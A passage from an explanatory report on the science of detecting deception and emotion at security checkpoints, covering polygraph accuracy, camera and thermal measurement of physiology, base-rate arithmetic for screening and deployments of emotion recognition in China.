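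This protects nervous people much better, as long as the details have not leaked. But the examiner has to know which detail to ask about. AVATAR's developers knew about the false papers, whereas an officer looking for an unknown plot among strangers does not know what to ask about.

### How accurate the polygraph is

The National Research Council reviewed the evidence on polygraph testing in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), at the request of the US Department of Energy. It found 57 studies good enough to use, though it considered the quality of the research generally low. It concluded that polygraph tests about a specific incident can distinguish lies from truth in people untrained in countermeasures at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection".

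The median accuracy in laboratory studies was 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This figure is the probability that a randomly chosen liar scores as more deceptive on the test than a randomly chosen honest person. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a cut-off halfway between the averages would catch about 78% of liars and flag 22% of honest people. The likelihood ratio would be about 3.5, similar to that for a raised brow in the televised appeals.

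That figure does not apply to security screening, where examiners typically have no known incident to ask about and instead ask broad questions about espionage or contact with foreign agents. The Council expected screening tests to be less accurate and concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough to justify relying on it to screen federal employees.

Researchers still disagree about the comparison question test. William Iacono and Gershon Ben-Shakhar reviewed the newer studies in 2019 and concluded that the evidence had improved little and that the Council's conclusions still held. Charles Honts, Steven Thurber and Mark Handler published a more favourable meta-analysis of 138 datasets in 2021.

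Much of the dispute is about how field studies establish who was lying. They often rely on confessions, and examiners tend to seek confessions from people who have just failed the polygraph. A guilty person who passes is less likely to be questioned further and confess, so the mistake may never enter the data. An innocent person who fails may also never be cleared, because the real culprit is not under suspicion. Missing these errors makes the test look more accurate than it is, though nobody can tell by how much.

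The evidence for the Concealed Information Test is stronger, at least in the laboratory. Ewout Meijer and colleagues pooled its results in 2014 and found that people who knew the hidden details differed from those who did not by 1.55 standard deviations in skin conductance and 0.89 in heart rate. By the same calculation as before, skin conductance would classify about 78% of people correctly. Burgoon and colleagues classified less than 56% correctly from faces. These were different experiments with different volunteers, but the gap is large enough to suggest that skin conductance carries information about recognition that the face mostly lacks.

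### What countermeasures do to accuracy

In its 2003 report, the National Research Council warned that people can deliberately alter every physiological signal that the polygraph records. They can do this without direct control over their sweat glands or blood vessels, because sympathetic nerves also respond to things people can control.

Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher measured the effect of countermeasures on the comparison question test in 1994. They recruited 120 people from the community and had 100 of them commit a mock crime. They trained 80 of these 100 in countermeasures before the test, and about half of those 80 beat it. They also found the countermeasures difficult to detect, either by watching the person or from the recordings.

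If half of trained liars beat a test, it can catch at most the other half. With a false-alarm rate of 22%, its likelihood ratio for trained liars would be at most about 2.3, compared with 3.5 for untrained ones. Countermeasures have also reduced the accuracy of the Concealed Information Test in experiments, even though that test protects innocent people better.

The trained volunteers had an unusual advantage, because experts had explained to them how the test worked. In earlier research by Honts and colleagues, guilty people who improvised countermeasures gained little from them. A frightened first-time smuggler would therefore probably do no better than the untrained liars, but an organised group could train its members.

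## Do physiological signals identify emotion, and can they be read at a checkpoint?

Sweating is hard to control, even for an attacker who has trained against the polygraph. But skin conductance, which rises with sweating, can show an officer that a person is reacting without showing which emotion they feel. People in a security queue are also not wearing electrodes, and a camera can pick up only some of the signals that electrodes can.

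### Does each emotion have its own bodily pattern?

If fear came with its own combination of changes in the heart, lungs, sweat glands and blood vessels, a machine could look for that combination and ignore travellers who were merely excited. Basic emotion theorists generally expect such patterns to exist. Constructionists expect the body's response to depend on what the person is getting ready to do, so fear of a dog and fear of an exam might have little in common physically.

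Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, pooled 202 laboratory studies in which researchers provoked an emotion in healthy adults and measured how far their bodies changed from a resting baseline. Skin conductance responses, the quick jumps that follow an event, increased by 0.61 standard deviations in fear, 0.50 in happiness, 0.48 in disgust and 0.45 in both anger and sadness, compared with 0.15 for neutral material. On average, people sweated more when an emotion was provoked, but the amount differed little between emotions. Heart rate also rose by similar amounts in fear (0.49) and anger (0.52).

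Breathing looked more promising. It sped up by 0.91 standard deviations in fear and 1.47 in anger, but by less than 0.5 in happiness and sadness. But the fear and anger figures come from only six and five samples, and results varied widely among them. Studies of heart rate in fear also disagreed, and chance explains less than a fifth of the variation in their results.

A pattern might still exist in the combination of signals, so Siegel and colleagues trained a classifier on 241 cases, each the average response of one study's participants to one emotion. It sorted them into six emotion categories and was right 31.5% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 17%, and answering "anger" every time would have scored 31.1%, because anger was by far the most studied emotion. The classifier correctly labelled four of the 37 fear cases and mislabelled 12 of the other 204 as fear, a likelihood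 ratio of about 1.8.

The classifier was trained on poor data. Most studies measured only a few signals, so more than half of the values were missing and the researchers had to estimate them. The data were also group averages, which could hide a pattern visible in individuals. Barrett was one of the two senior authors, so the paper comes from the constructionist side of the dispute.

Sylvia Kreibig reached a more favourable conclusion in 2010, after reviewing 134 publications. She found that physiological responses were considerably specific to particular emotions, especially when researchers divided emotions into subtypes. Robert Levenson, who also defends distinct patterns, argues that the films and pictures used in laboratories may be too weak to produce them. In a 1983 experiment, he, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen found that anger warmed people's fingers more than fear did.

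The meta-analysis could barely test that last claim. Only two of its samples included skin temperature in anger, and only one included it in fear. It also had a single fear sample for how much blood the heart pumps and for how much the blood vessels resist it, two measures that might separate a person preparing to fight from one preparing to flee. Levenson's objection about weak emotions also stands. The method of provoking an emotion explained very little of the disagreement between studies, but no laboratory method comes close to producing the terror of someone carrying a bomb.

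Some researchers now look for patterns in bodily signals without deciding in advance which emotions they should match. *Coherence and divergence in autonomic‐subjective affective space* argues for this approach, in which several signals are analysed together and the number of response types is estimated from the data. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* found that certain bodily states clustered in certain emotional film clips, which suggests that the states are at least partly specific to particular emotions. The volunteers, all healthy older adults, saw the clips in the same order, so part of the clustering may reflect how their bodies changed over the session.

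It seems quite likely that emotions have partly distinct physiological patterns, though nobody has shown a pattern consistent enough to identify fear in a stranger. The dispute matters less to a security agency than to psychologists, because even a perfect detector of fear would flag harmless people who are afraid.

### Damp palms with three different causes

Zaehringer and colleagues describe skin conductance as a measure of arousal rather than valence, and physical exertion can raise it without any emotion. At a checkpoint, finger sensors would probably show raised skin conductance in an attacker terrified of being caught, a passenger afraid of flying, and a passenger who has just run through the terminal to catch a flight.

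The officer could do better by waiting and asking questions. The runner's pulse and breathing should settle within several minutes, though she may sweat for longer because she is hot. Skin conductance has both quick responses and a slowly changing level, which is high in anyone who is hot or tense. If the runner's level is high but a question about her luggage produces no unusual jump, exertion is a good explanation.

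Waiting doesn't help screeners tell an attacker from a frightened flyer, because both stay afraid. Questioning may not help either, because the flyer may react to any question that implies suspicion, as an innocent person may during a polygraph test.

Heart rate gives a little more information in the laboratory, where it partly follows how pleasant or unpleasant a picture is. That relationship is of little use with people who have been walking, carrying bags and climbing stairs.

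### How a camera measures the body

Each heartbeat pushes a little more blood into the skin of the face. Blood absorbs light, especially green light, so the skin darkens slightly and then lightens again. The change is too small to see, but software can recover it from video by finding the face in each frame, averaging the colour over areas such as the cheeks and forehead, and removing changes too fast or too slow to be a pulse. This leaves a wave with one peak per heartbeat. Engineers call the technique remote photoplethysmography, after the method finger sensors use to detect the pulse with their own light.

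Breathing visibly moves the chest and shoulders, and it moves the head slightly. Radar can detect this movement through clothing. A thermal camera can also detect breathing, because exhaled air warms the nostrils and inhaled air cools them.

Thermal cameras can also pick up changes in skin temperature as blood flow changes. Stress researchers have concentrated on the skin around the eyes, which may warm quickly when someone is alarmed, and the tip of the nose, which tends to cool.

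In good conditions, the pulse measurements are usually accurate. *CAST-Phys* compared three programs on recordings of 61 seated volunteers under even artificial light. The best was wrong by 1.1 beats per minute on average. A measure that gives large errors more weight came to 4.5, so the program was usually very close but occasionally far off. These figures are errors in average heart rate over a whole recording. A screener would want to know whether the pulse jumped after a particular question, which is harder to measure.

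The same program was less successful at measuring breathing. Its estimates were off by 2.2 breaths per minute and had a correlation of only 0.33 with those from a chest sensor, so they accounted for about 11% of the real variation in breathing rate.

Sweating is the hardest of these signals to measure from a distance. A few studies suggest that cameras might be able to do it, but *CAST-Phys* left skin conductance out of its remote tests because the method was too undeveloped. Cameras measure heart rate best and breathing fairly poorly, and people can influence both. Cameras mostly can't measure sweating, which people find hardest to control.

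### What goes wrong

Some errors come from the measurement itself. When a person turns their head, the light on the cheek changes far more than it does with a heartbeat, and the software may mistake the movement for a pulse. Flickering lamps and shadows from passing people cause similar errors, and video compression can remove the faint colour changes that show the pulse. Even the seated volunteers in *CAST-Phys* spoiled some recordings by moving quickly or covering their faces in disgust. People at an airport also wear masks, scarves and make-up that cover the skin.

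The estimates also tend to be less accurate for darker skin, because melanin absorbs light before it can reach the blood and return to the camera, which weakens the signal. Engineers are trying to correct for this by training programs on more varied faces or on artificially altered ones. If an agency bought a system without testing it on travellers of all skin tones, the system might make more mistakes with some groups than with others.

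A better camera would not fix the remaining errors, because they come from real changes in the body that are unrelated to danger. Exercise, coffee, nicotine and some cold remedies can raise the heart rate. A fever warms the face, and so does coming indoors from the sun. Some people have an overactive thyroid or an irregular heartbeat, and others sweat heavily whatever they feel.

Drugs can also hide some signs of arousal. Beta blockers, which doctors prescribe for heart conditions and musicians sometimes take for stage fright, slow the heart. An attacker who took one would have a slower pulse without any training in emotional control, although his palms might still sweat.

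### Thermal cameras and the airport test

Thermal imaging attracted a lot of attention in 2002, when Ioannis Pavlidis, Norman Eberhardt and James Levine published a small experiment in *Nature*. They recruited 20 volunteers and had eight of them stab a mannequin, take $20 from it and then deny the crime. They used a thermal camera to look for sudden warming around the eyes as each person answered questions. This method correctly identified six of the eight guilty people and 11 of the 12 innocent ones. Polygraph examiners testing the same volunteers also caught six of the guilty, but cleared only eight of the innocent.

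The camera's likelihood ratio was 9, better than almost any other method researchers have tried. But that figure is based on one false alarm among 12 people, and a second false alarm would have halved the ratio. In its 2003 review of the polygraph, the National Research Council did not accept the experiment as adequate evidence that thermal imaging detects deception.

Lara Warmelink and colleagues tested thermal imaging in a real departure hall in 2011. They interviewed 51 passengers about their coming trips, some of whom told the truth and some of whom lied. The liars' faces warmed during the interview and the truth-tellers' did not, which replicated the basic effect. But the thermal readings were a weak test of individuals, correctly classifying 69% of liars and 64% of truth-tellers, for a likelihood ratio of about 1.9.

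The interviewers, who did not see the thermal readings, were more accurate than the readings. They correctly judged 77% of liars and 72% of truth-tellers, so liars were about 2.8 times as likely as truth-tellers to be judged as lying. Adding the thermal results to their judgements did not improve accuracy. An agency could reasonably conclude that it should spend its money on good interviewing. The study is small, and the liars had far less to fear than a smuggler would, but it is one of the few tests that used real passengers in an airport.

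### Future Attribute Screening Technology

The most ambitious attempt to measure travellers' physiological signals from a distance was the US Department of Homeland Security's Future Attribute Screening Technology (FAST). It was meant to detect mal-intent, which SPOT's officers were also supposed to look for. People would walk through a screening area and answer questions while sensors measured their pulse, breathing, facial temperature, eye movements, voice and expressions. Software would then combine the measurements and suggest who needed a longer interview.

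The department tested FAST on volunteers in Maryland in 2008. It told some of them to carry out a disruptive act, so it knew which ones had the "intent" that FAST was meant to detect. Afterwards a spokesman said FAST was about 78% accurate at detecting mal-intent and 80% at detecting deception. By 2011, when the department was trying the equipment outside the laboratory, officials put its accuracy at about 70%.

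A single accuracy figure does not show how many of the errors were false alarms. If FAST was equally accurate for both groups, 78% gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.5 and 70% gives about 2.3. Those would be respectable results for sensors that never touch the body, but like the results for the interview machines, they come from volunteers with little to lose. The department never published enough detail for outsiders to check the figures, and the project ended without FAST going into regular use at any airport or border.

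FAST's designers had a sensible reason to combine sensors, since independent errors tend to cancel out, but combining sensors does not cancel errors that they share. If movement spoils the pulse reading, the thermal camera may still work. But a passenger who is afraid of flying has a fast pulse, quick breathing and a tense voice for the same harmless reason, so five sensors that all register her fear provide hardly better evidence of hostility than one.

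### Face and body compared in newer recordings

Two datasets published in 2025 allow a direct comparison of facial and physiological signals, because the researchers recorded both at the same time. In *CAST-Phys*, volunteers watched 18 short videos and rated how aroused they felt and how pleasant the feeling was. The researchers then tested how well programs could predict whether each rating was high, neutral or low.

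The other study, *MMME* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), filmed 75 people trying to keep a straight face during 42 emotional clips. An experimenter watched them and flashed a reminder on a screen when their control slipped. The participants also wore sensors that recorded brain and heart activity, breathing, sweating and skin temperature. Coders found 634 microexpressions, and the researchers tested whether programs could identify the emotion behind each one from either three or seven categories.

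| Correct answers | *CAST-Phys*, arousal, 3 classes | *CAST-Phys*, valence, 3 classes | Ma and colleagues, 3 classes | Ma and colleagues, 7 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face alone | 45% | 43% | 75% | 48% |
| Body alone | 50% (pulse only) | 50% (pulse only) | 52% | 33% |
| Face and body together | 53% | 55% | 77% (with brain activity) | 49% (with brain activity) |
| Always choosing the commonest answer | about 40% | about 41% | 69% | 26% |

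Results from the two collections differ on whether the face or the body is more informative. In *CAST-Phys*, physiological signals were more informative than facial expressions. Poor software probably wasn't to blame for the face's low score, since three people who looked at the same frames guessed valence correctly only 45% of the time. Four volunteers reported the same pleasant excitement at the same moment of one video, but two looked amused and two looked blank.

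In the work by Ma and colleagues, the face had a large advantage over body signals. Their programs only had to classify moments when coders had already seen an expression, so a traveller who showed no microexpression would not be in the data. The datasets whose procedures they followed also assign emotion labels partly by which facial muscles move. The ratings in *CAST-Phys* are a more relevant target for a screener because they come from what people said they felt.

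The 52% figure for body signals overstates how informative they were. About 69% of the microexpressions were negative, so a program that ignored the sensors and always answered "negative" would have been right far more often. A fairer measure gives each category equal weight. On that measure, body signals scored 41%, compared with 33% for guessing and 72% for the face, so they contained some information, but not much.

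In *CAST-Phys*, sweating predicted arousal correctly only 41% of the time, about as often as always giving the most common answer would, although it is supposed to follow arousal more closely than the other signals do. The videos may have been too mild. The researchers suspect that people who watch a lot of online video need something stronger to move them.

Replacing the sensors with a camera reduced overall accuracy surprisingly little. Using the face, pulse and breathing taken from video, the programs predicted arousal correctly about 50% of the time and valence 52%. But using only the pulse from video, they predicted arousal correctly just 41% of the time, down from 50% with a finger sensor, even though the camera measured average heart rate well. Much of the useful information was in small variations from one beat to the next, and a few mistaken peaks are enough to ruin the measurement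 of these.

These results come from easier conditions than a checkpoint. The researchers chose the part of each video where the emotion should appear. For example, they ignored the first 38 seconds of one clip because nothing happened in them. An officer does not know when to expect a reaction. The researchers also divided the recordings into six groups and tested on each in turn, but they do not report keeping each person's recordings in a single group. The same people may therefore appear in both the training and test data, so accuracy on strangers could be lower.

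Ma and colleagues tested their face programs on people left out of training, so the 75% and 48% figures are for new faces. They describe this safeguard only for the face programs.

Programs can be much better at identifying a person's emotions when they have been trained on that person's own physiological data. *Brain and Body Emotional Responses* tested programs trained on a person's heart signal and skin temperature to distinguish that person's positive emotions from negative ones. One program had an F1 score of 94% and another only 60%, so the choice of program mattered too. A phone or watch could learn its owner's normal responses over months, but an airport has no such data for most passengers.

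Ma and colleagues also used heart rate to help find microexpressions in long recordings. About 73% of genuine microexpressions occurred when the person's heart was speeding up faster than their average for the recording. The researchers therefore discarded detections that did not meet this condition, which raised the best program's share of correct detections from 44% to 48%.

The improvement is odd. The rule rejects 27% of genuine microexpressions, so the program should have found fewer of them once the rule was applied, but the reported share stayed at exactly 41%. The shares for four other programs didn't change either. The detected expressions may all have been ones that pass the rule, but that is unlikely for all five programs, and the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

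### Choosing a signal for a checkpoint

The table compares the signals as a screener would encounter them. It lists contact and remote physiology separately because a camera cannot yet replace every sensor on the skin.

| Signal | How easily people control it | What it can distinguish | Use at a checkpoint | Main cause of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Fairly easily, but not completely | Particular emotions, weakly | Easy to film, even in a queue | Expressions with other causes, such as concentration |
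| Voice | Pitch and loudness fairly easily, fine irregularities hardly at all | Mostly arousal | Needs a conversation and a good microphone | Tiredness, ordinary nerves |
| Contact physiology | Breathing easily, heart rate partly, sweating hardly | Mostly arousal | Needs sensors on each traveller | Harmless fear |
| Remote physiology | Mostly pulse and breathing, so easier than sweating | Mostly arousal, with larger errors | Needs a still, uncovered face in good light | Exertion and movement |

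An airport could get around the limits of cameras by asking travellers to put their fingers on a sensor, which would measure sweating and probably give a more accurate pulse. But staff would have to let each person rest, record a baseline and wait several seconds after each question for the skin to respond. That might be practical for a few people already selected for an interview, but not for everyone in the queue.

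## What do the error rates mean when almost nobody is dangerous?

Most of the likelihood ratios so far come from experiments in which a large share of the volunteers were lying. An airport would use the same signals on crowds in which almost everyone is harmless, so even with a good ratio, a flagged traveller is very unlikely to be dangerous.

### One million travellers

Suppose 1,000,000 travellers pass through an airport and 10 of them are hostile. (All the figures here are invented.) A screening system has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, which would make it better than almost anything researchers have tested. It flags 8 of the 10 hostile travellers. It also flags 10% of the other 999,990, or 99,999 people. About 1 flagged person in 12,500 is hostile.

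Suppose the hostile travellers mask their fear well enough to cut the sensitivity to 20%. The system then flags 2 of them and the same 99,999 others, so about 1 flagged person in 50,000 is hostile. If the sensitivity falls to 10%, the system catches one hostile traveller, the same number officers would expect to find by searching a random tenth of the queue.

The rule for updating odds gives the same answers. Statisticians call it Bayes' rule in odds form, and it follows from counting. If there are H hostile travellers and N harmless ones, the system flags H × sensitivity of the first group and N × false-alarm rate of the second. Dividing one by the other gives:

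odds after a flag = (H ÷ N) × (sensitivity ÷ false-alarm rate)

If one traveller in 100,000 is hostile, the odds that a traveller is hostile are 1:99,999 before a flag. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to about 1:12,500, and a ratio of 2 raises them to about 1:50,000, while a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. The ratio would have to be about 100,000 for a flagged traveller to be as likely hostile as harmless, but the thermal camera that did so well in 2002 had a ratio of 9.

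Ten hostile travellers in a million is probably a large overestimate. Government auditors could trace only 23 journeys by terrorist suspects through SPOT airports, which handled about 2 billion passengers in just over four years. Even if the true number of such journeys were a hundred times higher, the rate would be roughly 1 in 870,000.

### Who gets flagged

Masking let six more hostile travellers through without sparing a single harmless one, because harmless people seldom know that they should practise looking calm.

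The agency could restore the sensitivity to 80% after the masking by flagging people on weaker signs. But if both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, it would then have to flag about two-thirds of all travellers.

Some people would also be falsely flagged more often than others, since a nervous flyer might set off the system on every trip. The National Research Council's 2003 report on the polygraph mentions evidence that truthful people may show the reactions expected of liars if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

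### The Council's spies

The same report contains a similar calculation for a polygraph test given to 10,000 government employees, 10 of whom are spies. The National Research Council assumed an accuracy of 0.90, which it considered higher than the polygraph could achieve in practice. The table compares the polygraph figures with those from the airport example.

| Case | People sought who are flagged | Others flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a flagged person is one of those sought |
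|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airport, no masking (invented) | 8 of 10 | 99,999 of 999,990 | 8 | 1 in 12,500 |
| Airport, masking (invented) | 2 of 10 | 99,999 of 999,990 | 2 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Airport, better masking (invented) | 1 of 10 | 99,999 of 999,990 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Polygraph set to catch most spies (National Research Council) | 8 of 10 | 1,598 of 9,990 | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| Polygraph set to limit false alarms (National Research Council) | 2 of 10 | 39 of 9,990 | 51 | 1 in 20 |

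A stricter threshold makes a failed polygraph about ten times as informative, but it lets 8 of the 10 spies pass. The test would still classify more than 99.5% of employees correctly, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of the test when spies are rare.

The base rate matters more than the threshold or the accuracy of the test. If the same polygraph were used on 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. So a test that is useful to detectives can still be a poor way to screen employees or airport passengers.

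Passing such a test is also very weak evidence that someone is harmless. With masking, the airport system leaves 899,999 travellers unflagged, and 8 of them are hostile. That is about 1 in 112,500, compared with 1 in 100,000 before the test. Yet the National Research Council found that many security officials believed someone who passes a polygraph is "cleared". It estimated that Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for years, would probably have passed three polygraph tests without trying to beat them.

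### A flag only leads to a second check

Supporters of screening can fairly reply that a flagged traveller only gets a closer look, much as a suspicious mammogram leads to a biopsy. The Council accepted this argument for medicine, where the second test is usually much more accurate than the first, but said the polygraph had no such follow-up test.

Airports are better placed, because a thorough search can find a weapon. But at 13 minutes each, the average for SPOT, searches for the 99,999 false alarms would take about 21,700 hours. That is 2,700 hours for each hostile traveller flagged, or 10,800 if hostile travellers mask their emotions. People are also worse at finding things they rarely see, as the cognitive scientist Jeremy Wolfe notes in Live Science's *Airport Security Unlikely to Spot Hard-to-Find Weapons*.

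Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, worked out how much the second check matters. Leaving out random searches, their model reduces to:

chance of stopping an attacker = basic detection + chance of a flag × (thorough detection − basic detection)

They guessed that the basic check finds an attacker's weapon 20% of the time and the thorough one 50%. A system that flags 80% of attackers for the thorough check would then stop 44% of them. If masking cuts the share flagged to 20%, the system stops 26%, compared with 20% when nobody is flagged. If the thorough check is no better than the basic one, flagging doesn't stop any more attackers.

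Martonosi and Barnett stress that nobody knows the real values, but the formula suggests where to spend money. If a system flags half of all attackers, improving both checks by five percentage points would stop another 5% of attackers. Achieving the same through better flagging would require raising the share of attackers flagged by about 17 points. On September 11, 2001, a computerised profiling system flagged six of the 19 hijackers, and staff selected three more because of their travel documents. All nine boarded, because the extra screening did not include a search for the box cutters they apparently used.

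### Combining weak signals

Independent tests can be powerful together because their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose the airport had two independent tests, each with 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-alarm rate, and searched only people who failed both. It would catch 64% of hostile travellers and flag 1% of the others, a combined likelihood ratio of 64. About 1 in 1,560 flagged people would be hostile.

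But under this rule, an attacker needs to pass only one of the tests to avoid a search. If masking cut one test's sensitivity to 20%, the pair would catch 16% of attackers. The airport could instead search anyone who failed either test, which would be harder to evade but would flag 19% of harmless travellers.

The larger problem is that signals of emotion are not independent. The imaginary fear-detecting camera from the first section had a likelihood ratio for hostility of about 1.4. Multiplying the ratios of ten such sensors gives 35, but that overstates the evidence because all ten respond to the same fear. Their combined ratio could not exceed 2.5, the ratio for a perfect detector of fear.

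A signal adds more if its errors have a different cause from those of the other signals. If intelligence narrowed the search to 1,000 travellers, one of them hostile, a traveller flagged by a test with a likelihood ratio of 8 would have about a 1 in 126 chance of being hostile. Detainees captured in Afghanistan in late 2001, an example the Council gives, were much better suited to a physiological test than people in an airport queue, because many of them may have belonged to Al Qaeda and interrogators could test whether they recognised details of its training camps.

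### Deterrence, and attackers under stress

Screening may also stop attacks by discouraging them. The men in the Oklahoma jail admitted more drug use when software was analyzing their voices. The Council thought polygraph screening probably deterred some spies, though it found little research on what makes deterrence work.

Martonosi and Barnett show that deterrence could matter a great deal. They assume that terrorists attack only if their chance of success is above some minimum, which could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Raising the chance of stopping an attacker from 35% to 40% then lowers the overall probability of a successful attack from 52% to 42%, because some groups give up. But the calculation applies equally to better scanners or more random searches, so deterrence favours behavioural screening only if attackers fear it more than the alternatives. A deterred group may also attack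 somewhere else.

Real attackers' greater stress might raise the sensitivity, but that alone would help little. If the example system caught all 10 hostile travellers, it would still flag 99,999 others, and the chance that a flagged person was hostile would rise only from 1 in 12,500 to 1 in 10,000.

Extreme stress would help much more if it let the agency raise the threshold. If only 1 harmless traveller in 10,000 scored above the new threshold, along with 80% of attackers, officers would have 108 people to check, 8 of them hostile. If scores followed a bell curve, the average attacker would have to score more than four and a half standard deviations above the average traveller. In the best laboratory tests of concealed knowledge, the difference in skin conductance was about one and a half standard deviations. An attacker would have to look more frightened than almost every traveller with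 a phobia and be unable to hide it.

### Opponents who test the system

Organised attackers can find out which of their members get flagged. A police official quoted in Route Fifty's *LAX goes reliably random* (2008) said that terrorists may watch a target for 18 to 36 months, and Los Angeles airport police began randomising their schedules to make such surveillance less useful. In 2002 Samidh Chakrabarti and Aaron Strauss described a simple way to beat a profiling system. A group sends its members on harmless trips, sees who gets extra screening, and gives the real mission to someone who did not. If the system has an 80% chance of flagging each attacker, independently of the others, a group of five has a 67% chance of finding at least one member who passes.

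Martonosi and Barnett point out that a trial run can also deter an attacker. In their example, a lone terrorist will attack only if he has at least a 25% chance of success. He has a 60% chance of being flagged. His attack would succeed 15% of the time if he is flagged and 80% of the time if he isn't. Without a trial run, he attacks and has a 41% chance of success. With one, he gives up if he is flagged, so the chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

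This result holds only if nobody can replace him. With the same figures, a group of two that sent whichever member passed would succeed about 51% of the time, and a group of five about 74%. Martonosi and Barnett reasonably question whether groups are that large, and whether the system would flag each member independently.

Probing is also less reliable against behavioural screening than against a profile based on identity or travel history. Someone who looks calm on a harmless trip may not look calm when carrying a bomb, although the harmless trips also give them practice.

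Masking cannot lower the chance of a random search, so some experts prefer random selection. William Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a single wrongdoer among N people. Person i has probability pᵢ of being the wrongdoer, and officers choose that person for each search with probability qᵢ. The average number of searches needed is the sum of pᵢ ÷ qᵢ. If officers search in proportion to risk, each term equals 1 and the total is N, the same as when they search everyone with equal probability. Profiling in proportion to risk gains nothing over random selection because officers keep searching the same high-risk but innocent people. The best rule is to search in proportion to the square root of the risk, so someone nine times as likely to be the wrongdoer is searched three times as often.

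Press's calculation assumes that officers will have repeated chances to catch an attacker. Meng (2012), in *Enhanced Security Checks at Airports*, replies that a suicide bomber has to be stopped the first time. In his example, officers can search 220 of 880 people and know everyone's risk accurately. The attacker escapes 75% of the time if they search at random, 34% if they use the square-root rule and 15% if they search the 220 riskiest people. Meng is right about the aim, but his result depends on knowing the risks accurately, and behavioural scores only estimate risk and can be influenced by the attacker.

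Other models allow attackers to adapt. In *The Paradox of Misaligned Profiling* (Holt, Kydd and colleagues, 2014), a terrorist group chooses what type of person to send and the defender chooses which type to search. In theory, the defender should concentrate on the types most capable of carrying out an attack, while the group mostly sends less capable people to avoid being searched. Paid volunteers broadly behaved this way in a laboratory version of the game. Purely random search would let the group send its most capable people without raising their chance of being searched. *Passenger Profiling and Screening for Aviation Security* finds that profiling does at least as well as no profiling even when attackers game it, provided the agency uses it optimally.

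These models support some targeting if the risk estimates are good, along with enough random searching that nobody can be sure of avoiding it. They give little reason to rely on emotional signals. If attackers learned to look calmer than ordinary travellers, so that the example system flagged only 5% of attackers, it would catch half as many as randomly searching the same number of people.

### What a fair field trial would measure

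Philip Rubin, who advised on the official SPOT study, told the House Science Committee that none of the techniques presented at a 2009 workshop on behavioural tools for intelligence work had gone through a careful field evaluation. In a fair trial, researchers have to plant people whose intentions they know. Airports already do something similar with baggage. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe software that inserts images of prohibited items into X-rays of real bags and records whether screeners notice them.

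The closest thing to such a trial for passengers is *Finding a needle in a haystack* (Ormerod and Dando, 2015), which sent people with false stories through security at international airports among ordinary passengers. Neither the screeners nor the participants knew the details of the comparison. Agents who questioned passengers and tested their accounts caught 66% of the deceptive ones, while agents who looked for suspicious behaviour caught less than 5%. Looking for suspicious behaviour would therefore beat a random search only if the agents flagged an even smaller share of ordinary passengers.

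In slides presented in 2015, Ormerod and Dando reported that the trial had about 200 participants per method, who were paid according to performance and could invent their own stories. Ormerod and Dando market the winning method through a company, so independent replication would be valuable. But the result suggests that what passengers say is more informative than how nervous they look.

A trial of affect recognition should measure the false-alarm rate as carefully as the sensitivity, and report it separately for nervous flyers, people with disabilities and different ethnic groups. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require screening about 30,000 harmless people without flagging any of them.

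The trial should also compare the system with random selection of the same number of people, and give both groups the same second check by officers who don't know why each person was chosen. The SPOT study failed on both the starting scores and the blinding. Researchers should fix the threshold in advance and test whether the signals add anything to the airport's existing checks.

Finally, some of the planted travellers should learn how the system works, practise masking and make trial runs, while others receive no preparation. The difference in sensitivity between the two groups would show how much an organised opponent could gain by preparing. No ethical trial can reproduce the fear of a real attack, but researchers could vary the rewards and penalties to see whether higher stakes make the planted travellers easier to detect or only make everyone more nervous.

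## Where is emotion recognition used for security now, and what does the law allow?

Some authorities have started using emotion recognition without waiting for a field trial of that kind. The best-documented recent example is at Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, China. According to *The party's AI* (2025), a report by the Australian security think tank ASPI, the prison introduced a face-recognition roll call that also flagged prisoners who seemed angry, so that a prison psychologist could step in.

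The camera at that roll call is used for both identification and emotion recognition, which news reports often confuse. Identification, which matches a face to a name, can be very accurate, but all the problems with scowls apply to recognising anger. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prisoners are angry one morning, and that the software does as well as someone looking for scowls in the photographs of actors, catching about 30% of the angry prisoners and wrongly flagging about 8% of the rest. It would flag 15 angry prisoners and 76 others. A talk with a psychologist may be a mild consequence, but prisoners who want to avoid one can learn to look blank by practising at each roll call.

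### Deployments, plans and sales pitches

Other Chinese institutions monitor emotion, though it is often unclear which signals they use. A compulsory drug rehabilitation centre in Wuhan says its software gives real-time warnings of "abnormal emotional fluctuations". According to ASPI, the software combines files, records of conversations and behavioural data, so it may not analyse faces. In 2019, Yancheng Prison, which holds high-profile inmates, was installing a system that produces a daily report on each prisoner, based partly on how they behave on camera. Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023, but the term covers many kinds of surveillance, so not all of them necessarily analyse emotions.

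The evidence on Chinese borders is older. TechNode (2019), summarising a Financial Times report, said that customs was the main user of emotion recognition in China and used it to look for nervousness, aggression and a likelihood of attacking others. The same report quoted a Chinese technology blogger who called it "a bit of a gimmick".

Sales material makes emotion recognition look more widespread than anyone has shown it to be. In 2021 the human rights group ARTICLE 19 identified dozens of companies offering it in China for schools, transport and public security, including cameras to watch a suspect's face during interrogation, according to The Star's *China growing use of emotion recognition tech raises rights concerns* (2021). The number of companies doesn't show how many systems were sold or put to use. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Lenovo, for example, had sold education technology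 to more than a dozen Chinese provinces and that its range included emotion recognition, but ARTICLE 19's researchers could not tell how many provinces had used the emotion recognition.

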